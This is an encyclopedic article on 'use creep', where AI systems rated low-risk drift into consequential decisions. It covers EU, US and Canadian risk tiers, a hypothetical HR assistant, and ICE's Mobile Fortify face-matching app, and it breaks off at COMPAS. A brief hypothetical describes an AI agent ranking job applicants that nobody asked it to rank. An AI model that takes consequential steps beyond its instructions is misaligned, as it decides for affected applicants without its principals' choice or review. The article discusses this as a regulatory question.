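# Use creep: how AI systems rated low-risk come to be used for consequential decisions

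## How AI systems are sorted into risk tiers

Use creep occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has been classified by risk comes to be used in ways that would have led to a stricter classification, and no one reclassifies it. For example, a company might install a chatbot to answer staff questions about holiday rules, and a year later its managers might rely on it to decide whom to promote. Even if the software is the same, the stakes are higher because a promotion is a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's liberty, health, income, work, education or access to services.

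Many laws, government policies and company rulebooks on AI sort systems or their uses into risk tiers, which determine how much scrutiny each receives. Use creep is a problem for rules of this kind. The main examples in this section are the European Union's AI Act, a 2025 memo that binds US federal agencies, and a Canadian directive for federal departments.

### Why regulators use tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview argues that most AI systems pose little or no risk, but that the rest can cause problems. It points out that people often cannot find out why a system produced a particular output, so a person who loses out on a job or a public benefit may struggle to show that the treatment was unfair. Risk tiers let lawmakers set strict rules for systems used in hiring or credit scoring without imposing the same paperwork on spam filters.

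Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and write technical documentation. The maker must also build in event logging and human oversight, and ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the maker carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, and after the sale it must monitor performance and report serious incidents. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs. None of these duties apply to a system in the lowest tier, so its maker has a commercial reason to want it there.

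### The EU AI Act

The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, classifies systems, mostly by what their makers intend them for. Four definitions in *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, matter most:

- A **provider** is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free.
- A **deployer** is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.
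- The **intended purpose** is the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.
- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, may bring about.

Under the EU AI Act, a software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. An agency that builds the tool for its own staff is both. If a manager asks a holiday-rules chatbot to rank employees for promotion, the Act counts this as misuse, even if the request was predictable. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for predictable misuse in their risk management, but a system's tier depends on its intended purpose.

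The European Commission draws the scheme as a pyramid with four levels. The top level contains nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and (since 2 December 2026) the generation of non-consensual intimate images. High-risk systems are on the next level, and *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

One route to the high-risk tier is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that product also needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

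The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. *EU Commission opens public discussion on draft guidelines*, by the law firm CMS, names the list's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches a specific use on the list, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or rating a loan applicant's credit. Even then, it can be exempt if its task is minor or preparatory.

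Below the high-risk tier, the Commission places systems with transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine or marking AI-generated content. The tiers overlap, because these duties also apply to high-risk systems, so a high-risk chatbot must meet both sets of requirements. Everything else falls into the bottom tier, where the Act imposes almost no obligations. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as chatbots. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates those models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose.

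#### Who decides, and when

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider is responsible for judging whether a system is meant for a high-risk use. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale, supervise this judgment, but no official approves a "not high-risk" classification before launch.

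If a provider's system matches an Annex III use but the provider relies on the exemption, Article 6 requires it to document that assessment before launch, register the system and give the document to the authorities on request. Article 6 places no such duty on a provider who concludes that its system matches no listed use. This second group is much larger, and a regulator who later wants to know why one of these systems was placed in its tier may find no written explanation.

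Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot always avoid the high-risk tier by how it defines a system's intended purpose. If it markets the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising and examples suggest they are allowed. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

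#### Dates and unfinished guidance

Lawmakers originally planned for the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved the dates to **2 December 2027** for Annex III uses and **2 August 2028** for products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers delayed the rules because the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would oversee the system. The European Parliament's researchers record that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026.

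The delay covers both the classification rules and the duties that follow from them. In December 2026, no provider is yet legally required to decide whether its system is high-risk, so any such label on a product in Europe is a prediction of how the system will be classified. Systems on the market before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

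The guidance on classification is also late. Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidelines with worked examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. In early September its help-desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, found no formal timetable for adoption, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect.

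### The US memo M-25-21

The US government has no general AI statute of this kind, but it has tiering rules for its own agencies. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memo M-25-21. The memo's upper tier, "high-impact", applies to uses of AI, regardless of which system is used.

Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, explains the test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). An agency has to determine whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action, and whether that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to things like housing, credit, jobs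 and government services. Much of the memo is about the hard question of what "principal basis" means when a person reviews the output.

Some uses are presumed to meet the definition. One such category is decisions on the terms of federal employment, including applicant screening, pay, promotion and dismissal. To rebut the presumption, an agency official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition.

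In Kupor's view, having AI draft a job announcement that an official then checks and adopts is generally not high-impact, but having AI rank the applicants is presumptively high-impact. An agency that used one product for both tasks would have to classify each use separately. These are his office's views, which he developed in consultation with the budget office, and each agency remains responsible for its own determinations.

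An agency can still use AI found to be high-impact, but it must either adopt minimum practices or ask its chief AI officer to waive one or more of them. The practices include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training and a way for affected people to appeal. Some of these steps come before launch, so the agency must classify a new use before then. Agencies had a year to comply for uses already running when the memo came out.

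In the US federal government, the agency that wants to use an AI system also classifies that use. The agency can see the use directly, whereas a European provider may never see the eventual uses of the product it classifies. But nobody outside the agency has to agree with its classification.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government adopted risk tiers in 2019, when the Treasury Board issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department that plans to use such a system fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and must publish the results before the system goes into production.

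The tier comes out of arithmetic. Officials answer questions about the project, the algorithm, the data, the type of decision and its likely effects, including how long those effects last and how easily someone could reverse them. Each answer carries points, and the total, as a share of the maximum, gives the level:

| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Expected effect of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
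| I | 0–25% | little or none, brief and reversible |
| II | 26–50% | moderate, short-term, probably reversible |
| III | 51–75% | high, lasting, hard to reverse |
| IV | 76–100% | very high, permanent, irreversible |

A second set of questions covers safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for these, the impact score falls by 15%. A project with a raw score of 55% would start in Level III, but the reduction would move it to Level II. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while the system may decide alone at Levels I and II. The level therefore depends partly on safeguards that officials describe before the system has handled any real cases.

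A scored questionnaire leaves less room for argument about legal categories than the EU or US tests do, and outsiders can read the published answers. But the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire, and its answers describe the use it plans at the time.

### How hard the first sorting is

Classifying an AI system is difficult even when nothing has changed since it was built. *AI Act* (2023), a study by appliedAI, illustrates this. In March 2023, while EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tried out the draft rules on 106 business systems. The study drew on a public library of AI applications in ten corporate functions, from purchasing to human resources. With partner companies, appliedAI turned the drafts into a sequence of four questions, which were whether something is an AI system, whether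 the regulation covers it, whether it is prohibited and, if not, whether it is high-risk.

The group rated 19 systems (18%) high-risk and 44 (42%) low-risk, and marked one as possibly prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40%). Depending on how those are classified, the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had forecast 5–15%. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

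Most of the raters' trouble came from the words that set the boundaries of the categories. They could not tell when recommending a task to a worker became allocating it, or whether a bank legally required to screen for money laundering does so "on behalf of" the police. They were also unsure whether a predictive-maintenance system that is not physically part of a machine counts as one of its safety components.

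The figures are weak evidence about the Act as it now stands, because the text changed before adoption, the sample was illustrative, and appliedAI had an interest in clearer and narrower rules. It also reported that EU officials expected most of the unclear cases to fall in the lower tier. Some of the doubts lasted, though, and in the 2026 amendment the European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of "safety component" because the original was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified.

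## What counts as use creep

A classification can be right on the day someone makes it and wrong a year later, because people find new things to do with the software. The later change counts as use creep when four conditions hold:

1. Someone fixed a risk tier for the system, or at least a stated purpose.
2. The use of the system later changed.
3. The new use would have earned a higher tier.
4. Nobody reclassified the system or its new use.

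A system that never had a risk tier or a stated purpose cannot undergo use creep, though it may be just as risky. If the owners reclassify a system when its use changes, that is not use creep either. Use creep need not cause harm. The new use may be lawful and even sensible, but nobody has carried out the checks that the rules require for it.

### Function creep, the older idea

Scholars of surveillance and technology law have long complained about "function creep", the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore "contestable". Each part of this definition bears on AI.

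A system's *proper activity* is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. The teaching page *function creep*, from a digital ethics course in Utrecht, gives the example of a hammer that can crush a skull, although its function is to hit nails. Someone therefore has to judge what is proper, and the page raises the question of who gets to do so.

A *transformative* change is a change in kind. A police DNA database that holds more offenders each year has only grown. If officers begin to search it for the relatives of unknown suspects, they are using it differently, and it now affects people who never committed a crime.

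*Imperceptibly* qualifies "transformative". People may see every step perfectly well and miss only that the steps add up to a different activity.

The change is *contestable* because it alters something important before anyone has debated it. Koops uses this point to distinguish function creep from innovation. Function creep worries people partly because of the change itself and partly because those responsible have not acknowledged that it needs discussion. Calling something "function creep" is a way to demand that discussion.

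Use creep keeps this structure but ties it to records that an auditor can check. The assigned tier or stated purpose replaces "proper activity", and the boundary between tiers replaces "transformative". This makes the concept narrower. A company might install a system to control entry to its site and later use it to track attendance. That is function creep, but it is use creep only if the applicable rules put attendance tracking in a higher tier. Some writers also apply the term function creep to data alone. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026), for instance, defines it as the unintended use of data for another purpose and applies it to criminal records in background checks. Use creep concerns the system, wherever its data came from.

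### Is creep the exception or the rule?

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, Kornweitz objects to the idea of creep itself. He argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so changes of function are normal. In his view, calling each change "creep" presents something routine as an anomaly and implies that somebody otherwise has the system under control. He adds that powerful actors decide what counts as a system's purpose, and that the word "creep" takes their decision as the baseline.

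Others share his view that repurposing is routine. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut*, which argues that the same statistical tools can find customers about to switch phone company and help track terrorists. Andrejevic calls the resulting function creep "all but irresistible". On risk tiers, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that a model that looks low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes once someone builds it into a larger decision process.

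Kornweitz argues persuasively that repurposing is ordinary, and general-purpose assistants, which vendors sell for many tasks, strengthen his case. But repurposing can be common and still worth identifying, just as a tax office needs a due date even though many people file late. His description of the "standard view" also fits Koops only in part. By Kornweitz's own account, Koops recommends regularly assessing how a system functions and discussing possible creep, which would be odd advice if Koops thought creep was a rare accident.

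The objection about who sets the purpose is harder to answer. Under the EU and US rules, the organisation that wants to sell or use a system is usually the first to classify it, and it has reasons to prefer a low tier. Any measure of creep starts from that classification. If the stated purpose is vague, creep is harder to prove because almost any later use will fit it.

Kornweitz's main case also shows a limit of the concept. The UN World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics firm with ties to intelligence agencies. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the Americans. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The workers were in real danger even though no data processing had changed. This is not use creep under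 the four conditions, because no new use had begun, so a check for use creep would miss this kind of harm.

A third position accepts much of Kornweitz's diagnosis but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine researchers who train a model to detect depression from the speech of volunteer psychiatric patients. Models trained on anonymised data could later be used in insurance scoring or to screen job applicants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier concede that purpose limits are often impossible to enforce against powerful models, but they still want to extend those limits from data to trained models.

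For risk tiers, it makes sense to use Koops's definition and, following Kornweitz, to say that organisations should expect uses to change. They can fairly be blamed for leaving the old tier in place after a change, but not for the change itself.

### An HR assistant, step by step

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff still screen and rank job applicants by hand, but they may have the assistant summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. The hypothetical example below adds a harmless step before these two and one that goes further after them.

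In January a firm gives all its staff an AI assistant, and the IT department records it in the firm's inventory of AI systems as a low-risk aid for writing and searching. In March, HR staff use it to polish job adverts. By June they are pasting in CVs and asking for short summaries. In September a recruiter with 80 applicants asks for a table comparing them. By December the recruiters ask it for the best twelve and interview those.

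| What HR staff do | Has the use changed? | Would it earn a higher tier? | Use creep, if nobody reclassifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish adverts | No, this is writing help | No | No |
| Summarise CVs | Yes, on most readings | Disputed | Disputed |
| Compare candidates | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Take the shortlist | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The January entry in the inventory meets the first condition, but a critic could call it a poor baseline. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems lack the initial conformity assessment that gives other systems a reference point. If the vendor advertised the assistant for nearly everything, it could be high-risk from the start under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which would make the vendor's low tier a misclassification. But the firm's own entry is a separate classification with a narrower purpose, so it can still go out of date.

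Whether the use has changed depends on how one describes it. Risk tiers sort uses mostly by the decisions they inform, so they follow the description an applicant would give, that in March the software helped the firm describe a job and by June it was describing people. An engineer might say that nothing changed, because the software took in text and produced text all year.

The summaries are the disputed part. A recruiter who reads every CV and uses the summaries as a reminder could call them clerical help. But a summary might leave out the reason for a career break, or a foreign qualification that the model did not recognise, and a recruiter who reads only the summary would not know. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a law-firm note for employers, reports that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when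 a human makes the final choice. Whether the summaries count as use creep therefore depends on how the recruiters use them, especially whether they still open the original CVs, and the firm may not know this.

Schnurr finds it unclear whether EU law would make the firm the provider of a high-risk system at this point, and he worries about a low threshold. If summarising a CV were enough, many ordinary employers would take on duties meant for makers of high-risk systems. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. Those companies have an interest in a high threshold, but the worry is still reasonable. He gives a similar example of a university where teaching staff have the assistant write sample solutions, then grade students by hand against them. The assistant never processes the students' answers, but it helps set the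 standard for grading them.

By December there is little doubt that this is use creep, because the software picks who gets an interview and 68 people are eliminated without anyone having to read their CVs. The US personnel office's distinction between drafting a job announcement and ranking the applicants supports this conclusion.

The firm has failed to reclassify the system all year, but this matters only from the point when its use would have put it in a higher tier. That point came in June if summaries are enough to change the tier, or in December if only the shortlist is. In a firm like this, the IT department may understand the tiers but not know about the CVs, while the HR manager knows about the CVs but has never seen the inventory.

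### Who changes the use

In the HR story, the staff changed the use themselves, in small steps and to save time. Schnurr asks the EU's forthcoming guidance to address this case, in which the everyday actions of a deployer's employees gradually lead a system to support high-risk purposes. No one makes a decision that an auditor could later find. Staff may also adjust their goals to fit the tool, which the Utrecht page calls "reverse adaptation", a term from the political theorist Langdon Winner. A recruiter who likes the comparison tables may start to favour qualities that fit into a table, such as degrees and years of experience, over those that show only in an interview.

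Management can make the same change all at once. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company connects a general chat system to its recruiting software, so that it takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The result is about the same as what the HR staff were doing by December. But here people had to approve the project and write the prompt template, so the company had a clear opportunity to ask about the risk tier, and there is usually a document from that point.

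A provider can also cause use creep by changing the product's stated purpose. If the assistant's provider publishes a ready-made "rank my applicants" template, many customers may adopt the new use within weeks. Their inventories will still show the old description, because those firms only installed an update.

The remaining possibility is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Suppose a manager tells one to fill the warehouse vacancies by Friday. It posts the adverts, reads the CVs, ranks the applicants and books the interviews, though nobody asked for a ranking. Schnurr argues that the EU rule on changes of purpose suits this situation badly, because the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour and no one deliberately chose to deploy it for recruitment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an agent's tier depends on the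 field it works in, whatever its architecture, and that its maker should consider how customers will use it and what other uses are foreseeable. One could reply that the manager's goal already included a ranking, since filling a vacancy means choosing someone. This disagreement doesn't affect whether the case counts as use creep, because the use changed, the new use belongs in a higher tier, and the condition doesn't specify who has to cause the change.

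### Neighbouring problems

Several other things can go wrong with a classified system, and they call for different remedies.

**Misclassification** means that the tier was wrong on the day someone assigned it. If the firm had bought the assistant to shortlist applicants but entered it as a writing aid, the tier would have been wrong even though the use never changed. To tell this from use creep, an auditor has to find out what people planned and what the vendor advertised when the firm assigned the tier. Misclassification can also follow use creep. If the IT department had reviewed the assistant in December and kept it in the low tier, the fault from then on would be misclassification, because the department would have chosen the wrong tier.

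**Model drift** is a fall in accuracy that occurs because the world no longer resembles the model's training data. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. A respiratory outbreak brings in many more older patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. By Ferrario's criteria, the result may no longer be the same system, unless the provider had planned for such changes. But the hospital still uses it for the same purpose. The HR assistant, by contrast, could stay identical all year while its use changed completely.

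**Added features** make new uses possible but do not cause them. If the vendor adds a button for comparing documents and no one in HR uses it, the system's risk tier still fits. The HR staff went from using the system for adverts to using it for shortlists without any new features.

In the EU AI Act, a **substantial modification** is a change to a system that is already high-risk. The provider must not have foreseen the change in the original conformity assessment, and the change must either affect compliance or alter the assessed purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of a system that moves from supporting a decision to making it automatically. Use creep can involve the same kind of change, but it starts with a system rated low-risk. Schnurr describes a retailer that uses a high-risk tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, and whose HR department then uses it to evaluate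 existing staff for promotion. That probably counts as a substantial modification, but it is not use creep under the Act, because the tool was already high-risk and had no higher permitted tier to enter.

**Deliberate misuse** is harder to separate from use creep. Suppose the firm forbids staff to paste in CVs, and one recruiter does it secretly. All four conditions could hold, but it is still better to treat this as a breach, because the recruiter knows the rule and the remedy is to enforce it. People involved in use creep typically think they are doing their jobs. If the manager finds out and lets the practice continue, it becomes the firm's practice, and the firm should then reclassify the system or stop the practice. The Act's category of reasonably foreseeable misuse does not help separate the two, because it covers both innocent and knowing misuse.

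**Using a system for the same purpose on more people** raises the number who could suffer from an error, but the risk tier usually stays the same. A chatbot that explains holiday rules still has the same purpose when the firm grows from 50 employees to 5,000. But *Update Opacity* lists a new target population among the changes to a system's intended purpose, and a medical tool for adults may well need a new assessment if doctors begin to use it on children. Schnurr's retailer falls between these cases when it extends its tool from entry-level roles to every job it advertises.

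### Two hard variants

Schnurr also asks what happens when a vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath a hiring tool with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly. His tool is high-risk from the start, so the issue there is substantial modification. The HR assistant is a better test for use creep because it starts in a low tier. Suppose its vendor swaps the model in July, while the staff are still using it to summarise CVs. The swap itself is not creep, even if the summaries become much better or much worse, because the task is the same. But it may lead to creep if the new summaries are so good that recruiters stop opening the CVs, because the recruiters would then be using the tool differently. An auditor who looked only at the vendor's update log would find the date of the swap but miss this change in use.

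In Schnurr's other variant, HR staff lower the cut-off score for a shortlist through a settings menu that the vendor provides. He observes that the risk profile may shift even though the code and training data haven't changed. A lower cut-off lets more applicants pass, but whether it amounts to use creep depends on what happens to applicants who still score below it.

Suppose a low-tier tool only puts a "read first" star on promising applications, and recruiters need to choose twelve of 80 applicants to interview. With the cut-off score at 70, ten applicants get a star, so the recruiters have to go through the other 70 CVs to fill the remaining places. They lower the cut-off to 50, and 45 applicants get a star. That is more than enough to fill the interviews, so the recruiters stop opening the other 35 CVs. The cut-off used to set the reading order but now excludes people, and that kind of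 use belongs in a higher tier. The cut-off score is a poor guide to whether this has happened, because the same change would have been harmless in a firm whose recruiters read every CV.

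## Tools moved to a new setting or a new kind of decision

The recruiters in the HR example are invented, but organisations do move tools this way. In each of the four cases below, the tool stayed much the same, but someone took it to a new setting or used it to inform a new kind of decision. Only the first case involves an official risk tier for AI, so the baseline for the other three is the purpose the maker or owner stated.

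### Face matching at the border and on the street

US law requires Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that staffs the country's ports of entry, to record arrivals and departures with biometrics. CBP does this with the Traveler Verification Service, which compares a photograph of a traveller's face with images the government already holds. The *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018), published by CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gives recording entries and exits as the reason for the system.

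In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, began using the same matching system through a phone app called Mobile Fortify. CBP developed the app, and ICE has used it since 20 May 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. 404 Media revealed the app a month later in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, based on leaked emails. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes an email that told deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

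An officer photographs a face, and the phone sends the picture to CBP, whose systems search for similar faces and return possible matches with names and other personal details. If no face matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingers, and the app checks the prints against the government's largest biometric database. CBP runs the AI models that do the matching, using technology from the Japanese company NEC, and ICE does not own them.

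#### Why the street is harder

At an airport gate, CBP knows who is booked on the flight, so it can compare a traveller's face with a short list. An officer on the street may not know who a person is and has to search a far larger collection. A version of the app meant for local police searches more than 250 million records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

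Searching a larger collection produces more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. Comparing a face with a list of 300 passengers would then carry about a 0.03% chance of a false match, while comparing it with 250 million records would produce about 250 false matches on average. A real system can require a closer resemblance, but it will then miss more true matches. It can also show only the best candidates, but even the best candidate can be a stranger, especially if the collection has no picture of the person.

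The photographs are also worse. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, argues that tilted heads, low contrast and poor resolution are known causes of error and are more common in phone pictures from the street than in CBP's pictures at the border. Wired's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, which draws on DHS records, concludes that the app's design is unsuited to identifying people reliably on the street.

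The decision changed along with the setting. When CBP officers have trouble with a match at the border, they look at other evidence, such as a passport. ICE, however, has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

#### The privacy reviews

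DHS uses a short form called a privacy threshold analysis to decide whether a new technology needs a full privacy impact assessment. Mobile Fortify needed one, according to its analysis, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE then decided that existing assessments of other systems were enough.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and 24 other organisations objected to this in a letter to DHS. One of the assessments that the privacy officers relied on covers people whom ICE is investigating or may deport. Immigration officers can use Mobile Fortify on anyone, and according to the threshold analysis, they are expected to scan people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". People cannot refuse a scan, and DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that match nobody. The shortcut resembles a failure to reclassify, because the privacy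 officers used an assessment of one group of people in place of an assessment of another.

EPIC's letter dates the analysis to 12 May 2025, eight days before officers began to use the app. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists it under February. Whichever date is correct, the reviewers knew about the new use and chose not to assess it separately.

DHS had also removed a rule that would have limited the app. Directive 026-11, from September 2023, barred officers from using a face-recognition identification as the sole basis for enforcement. In November 2025 EPIC was still asking whether the directive applied. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), filed the following July, alleges that the government rescinded the directive along with a 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps. Wired's records also indicate that the app was approved after DHS dismantled its central privacy reviews and dropped its department-wide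 limits on face recognition.

#### A high-impact label with unfinished safeguards

DHS published its 2025 inventory in late January 2026 and labelled Mobile Fortify "high-impact", the upper tier in the federal memo M-25-21. The label was right, because the app identifies people for law enforcement and its results can lead to detention. But the same entry listed testing before deployment, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeals process as "in progress", although ICE officers had already been using the app for eight months. ICE answered the question about potential impacts by saying that its impact assessment would identify them.

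According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the memo gave agencies until April 2026 to meet the minimum practices or stop using a high-impact tool. This one-year grace period for existing uses is a poor fit for Mobile Fortify, because ICE started using the app a few weeks after the memo appeared. The January entry does not show whether ICE later finished the missing steps or obtained a waiver. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

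Mobile Fortify is a clear case of function creep, but it does not meet the four conditions for use creep. DHS gave the new use its own entry and put it in the top tier, high-impact. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that CBP's traveller systems are also labelled high-impact, so the technology had no higher tier to move into. The work that the tier requires lagged behind the technology's use on the street.

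#### Errors and official replies

The best-documented error comes from a raid in Oregon in late 2025, when officers photographed a detained woman and ran her picture through the app twice. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports the court's findings that the first search returned a "similar person", though the officer was not sure it was her, and the second returned someone else. 404 Media reports that a CBP official, apparently testifying about the same woman, said both names were wrong. The judge noted that only fingerprints could have established who she was.

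Another case that critics often cite probably involved a different biometric check. In April 2025, ICE held a US citizen for 30 hours after an incorrect "biometric confirmation of his identity". Senator Edward Markey (2025) and eight colleagues included the case in a letter to ICE about Mobile Fortify, but the arrest came before the app's launch date in the inventory. The case is evidence about how ICE treats a match, but only weak evidence about the app.

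Wired reports an estimate that ICE has used the app more than 100,000 times. Nobody outside the government knows how many of those scans gave a wrong name. In September 2025, the senators asked whether ICE had tested the app's accuracy, whether it recorded mistaken identifications, and whether officers could scan protesters. ICE had not replied a month after their 2 October deadline. When 404 Media asked about face recognition on the street, DHS would neither confirm nor deny "law enforcement capabilities or methods", although CBP confirmed that agents were using the app.

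#### From federal agents to local police

A second move is from federal agents to state and local officers. Under a programme called 287(g), after a section of immigration law, ICE authorises these officers to do some immigration work. In November 2025 404 Media reported that CBP had released an app for them called Mobile Identify. In June 2026 a privacy document on ICE's website described a similar tool, the Task Force Module. Biometric Update believes this is Mobile Fortify, but the published documents do not establish whether the three names refer to one product.

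The local officer photographs someone and receives a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from the agency. The officer has little to weigh and does not know the person's citizenship when taking the picture. The app tags the photograph with its location, CBP keeps it, and nobody gives the person a privacy notice.

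ICE's privacy office again found that the project required a full assessment, and again accepted existing assessments. It approved the module for three years, or until the collection or use of personal information changes. That condition is a kind of reclassification trigger, but it works only if ICE notices the change and reports it to its own privacy office.

*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that more than a thousand agencies could receive ICE's facial recognition app. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some already had it. Thousands of officers in separate departments would be harder to train and audit than ICE's own staff, and Biometric Update found no public account of how ICE would train or audit them.

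#### In court

Judges have ruled in two cases that involve the app, and neither ruling decided whether the scanning is lawful.

The woman whom the app misidentified is the lead plaintiff in an Oregon challenge to ICE's warrantless arrests. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction, finding that officers had probably made unlawful arrests because they had not assessed whether each person was likely to flee before the officers could get a warrant. The app's failures were part of the evidence.

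Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operation in the Chicago area. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged a "Biometric Scanning Policy" as well as street patrols, warrantless arrests and the use of riot-control weapons. That month, video from Aurora, Illinois, showed Border Patrol agents using face recognition on teenagers outside a high school (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026, *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors*). Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit on 30 November because many agents had left Illinois before the state filed it, so any future misconduct was only speculation. She added that she did not condone the government's actions. The state and city have until 1 February 2027 to try again, according to a *Chicago Sun-Times* report relayed by Miller (2026) in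 *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*.

EPIC's suit, filed in California in July 2026 with three US citizens, alleges that DHS secretly adopted a policy of recording people who watch or protest against immigration agents. One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland, says a Border Patrol agent got out of his car to tell her that he had "facial recognition". The complaint also alleges that DHS retaliated against observers, in some cases by cancelling their membership of programmes that speed travellers through airport checks. DHS monitors members of those programmes through its Automated Targeting System, where it also stores photographs from the local-police app. If the allegations are true, DHS has used a system for checking travellers on people in the street, and the information agents collected there has affected how people travel.

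The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE’s Use of Mobile Fortify* describes a separate suit for records about the app.

### COMPAS at sentencing

COMPAS is a questionnaire and scoring tool from the US company Northpointe, now called equivant. It estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime and lists needs such as drug treatment or housing. Corrections staff use it to decide how closely to supervise people and which programmes to offer them. No AI risk tier applied to COMPAS when judges began to see its scores.

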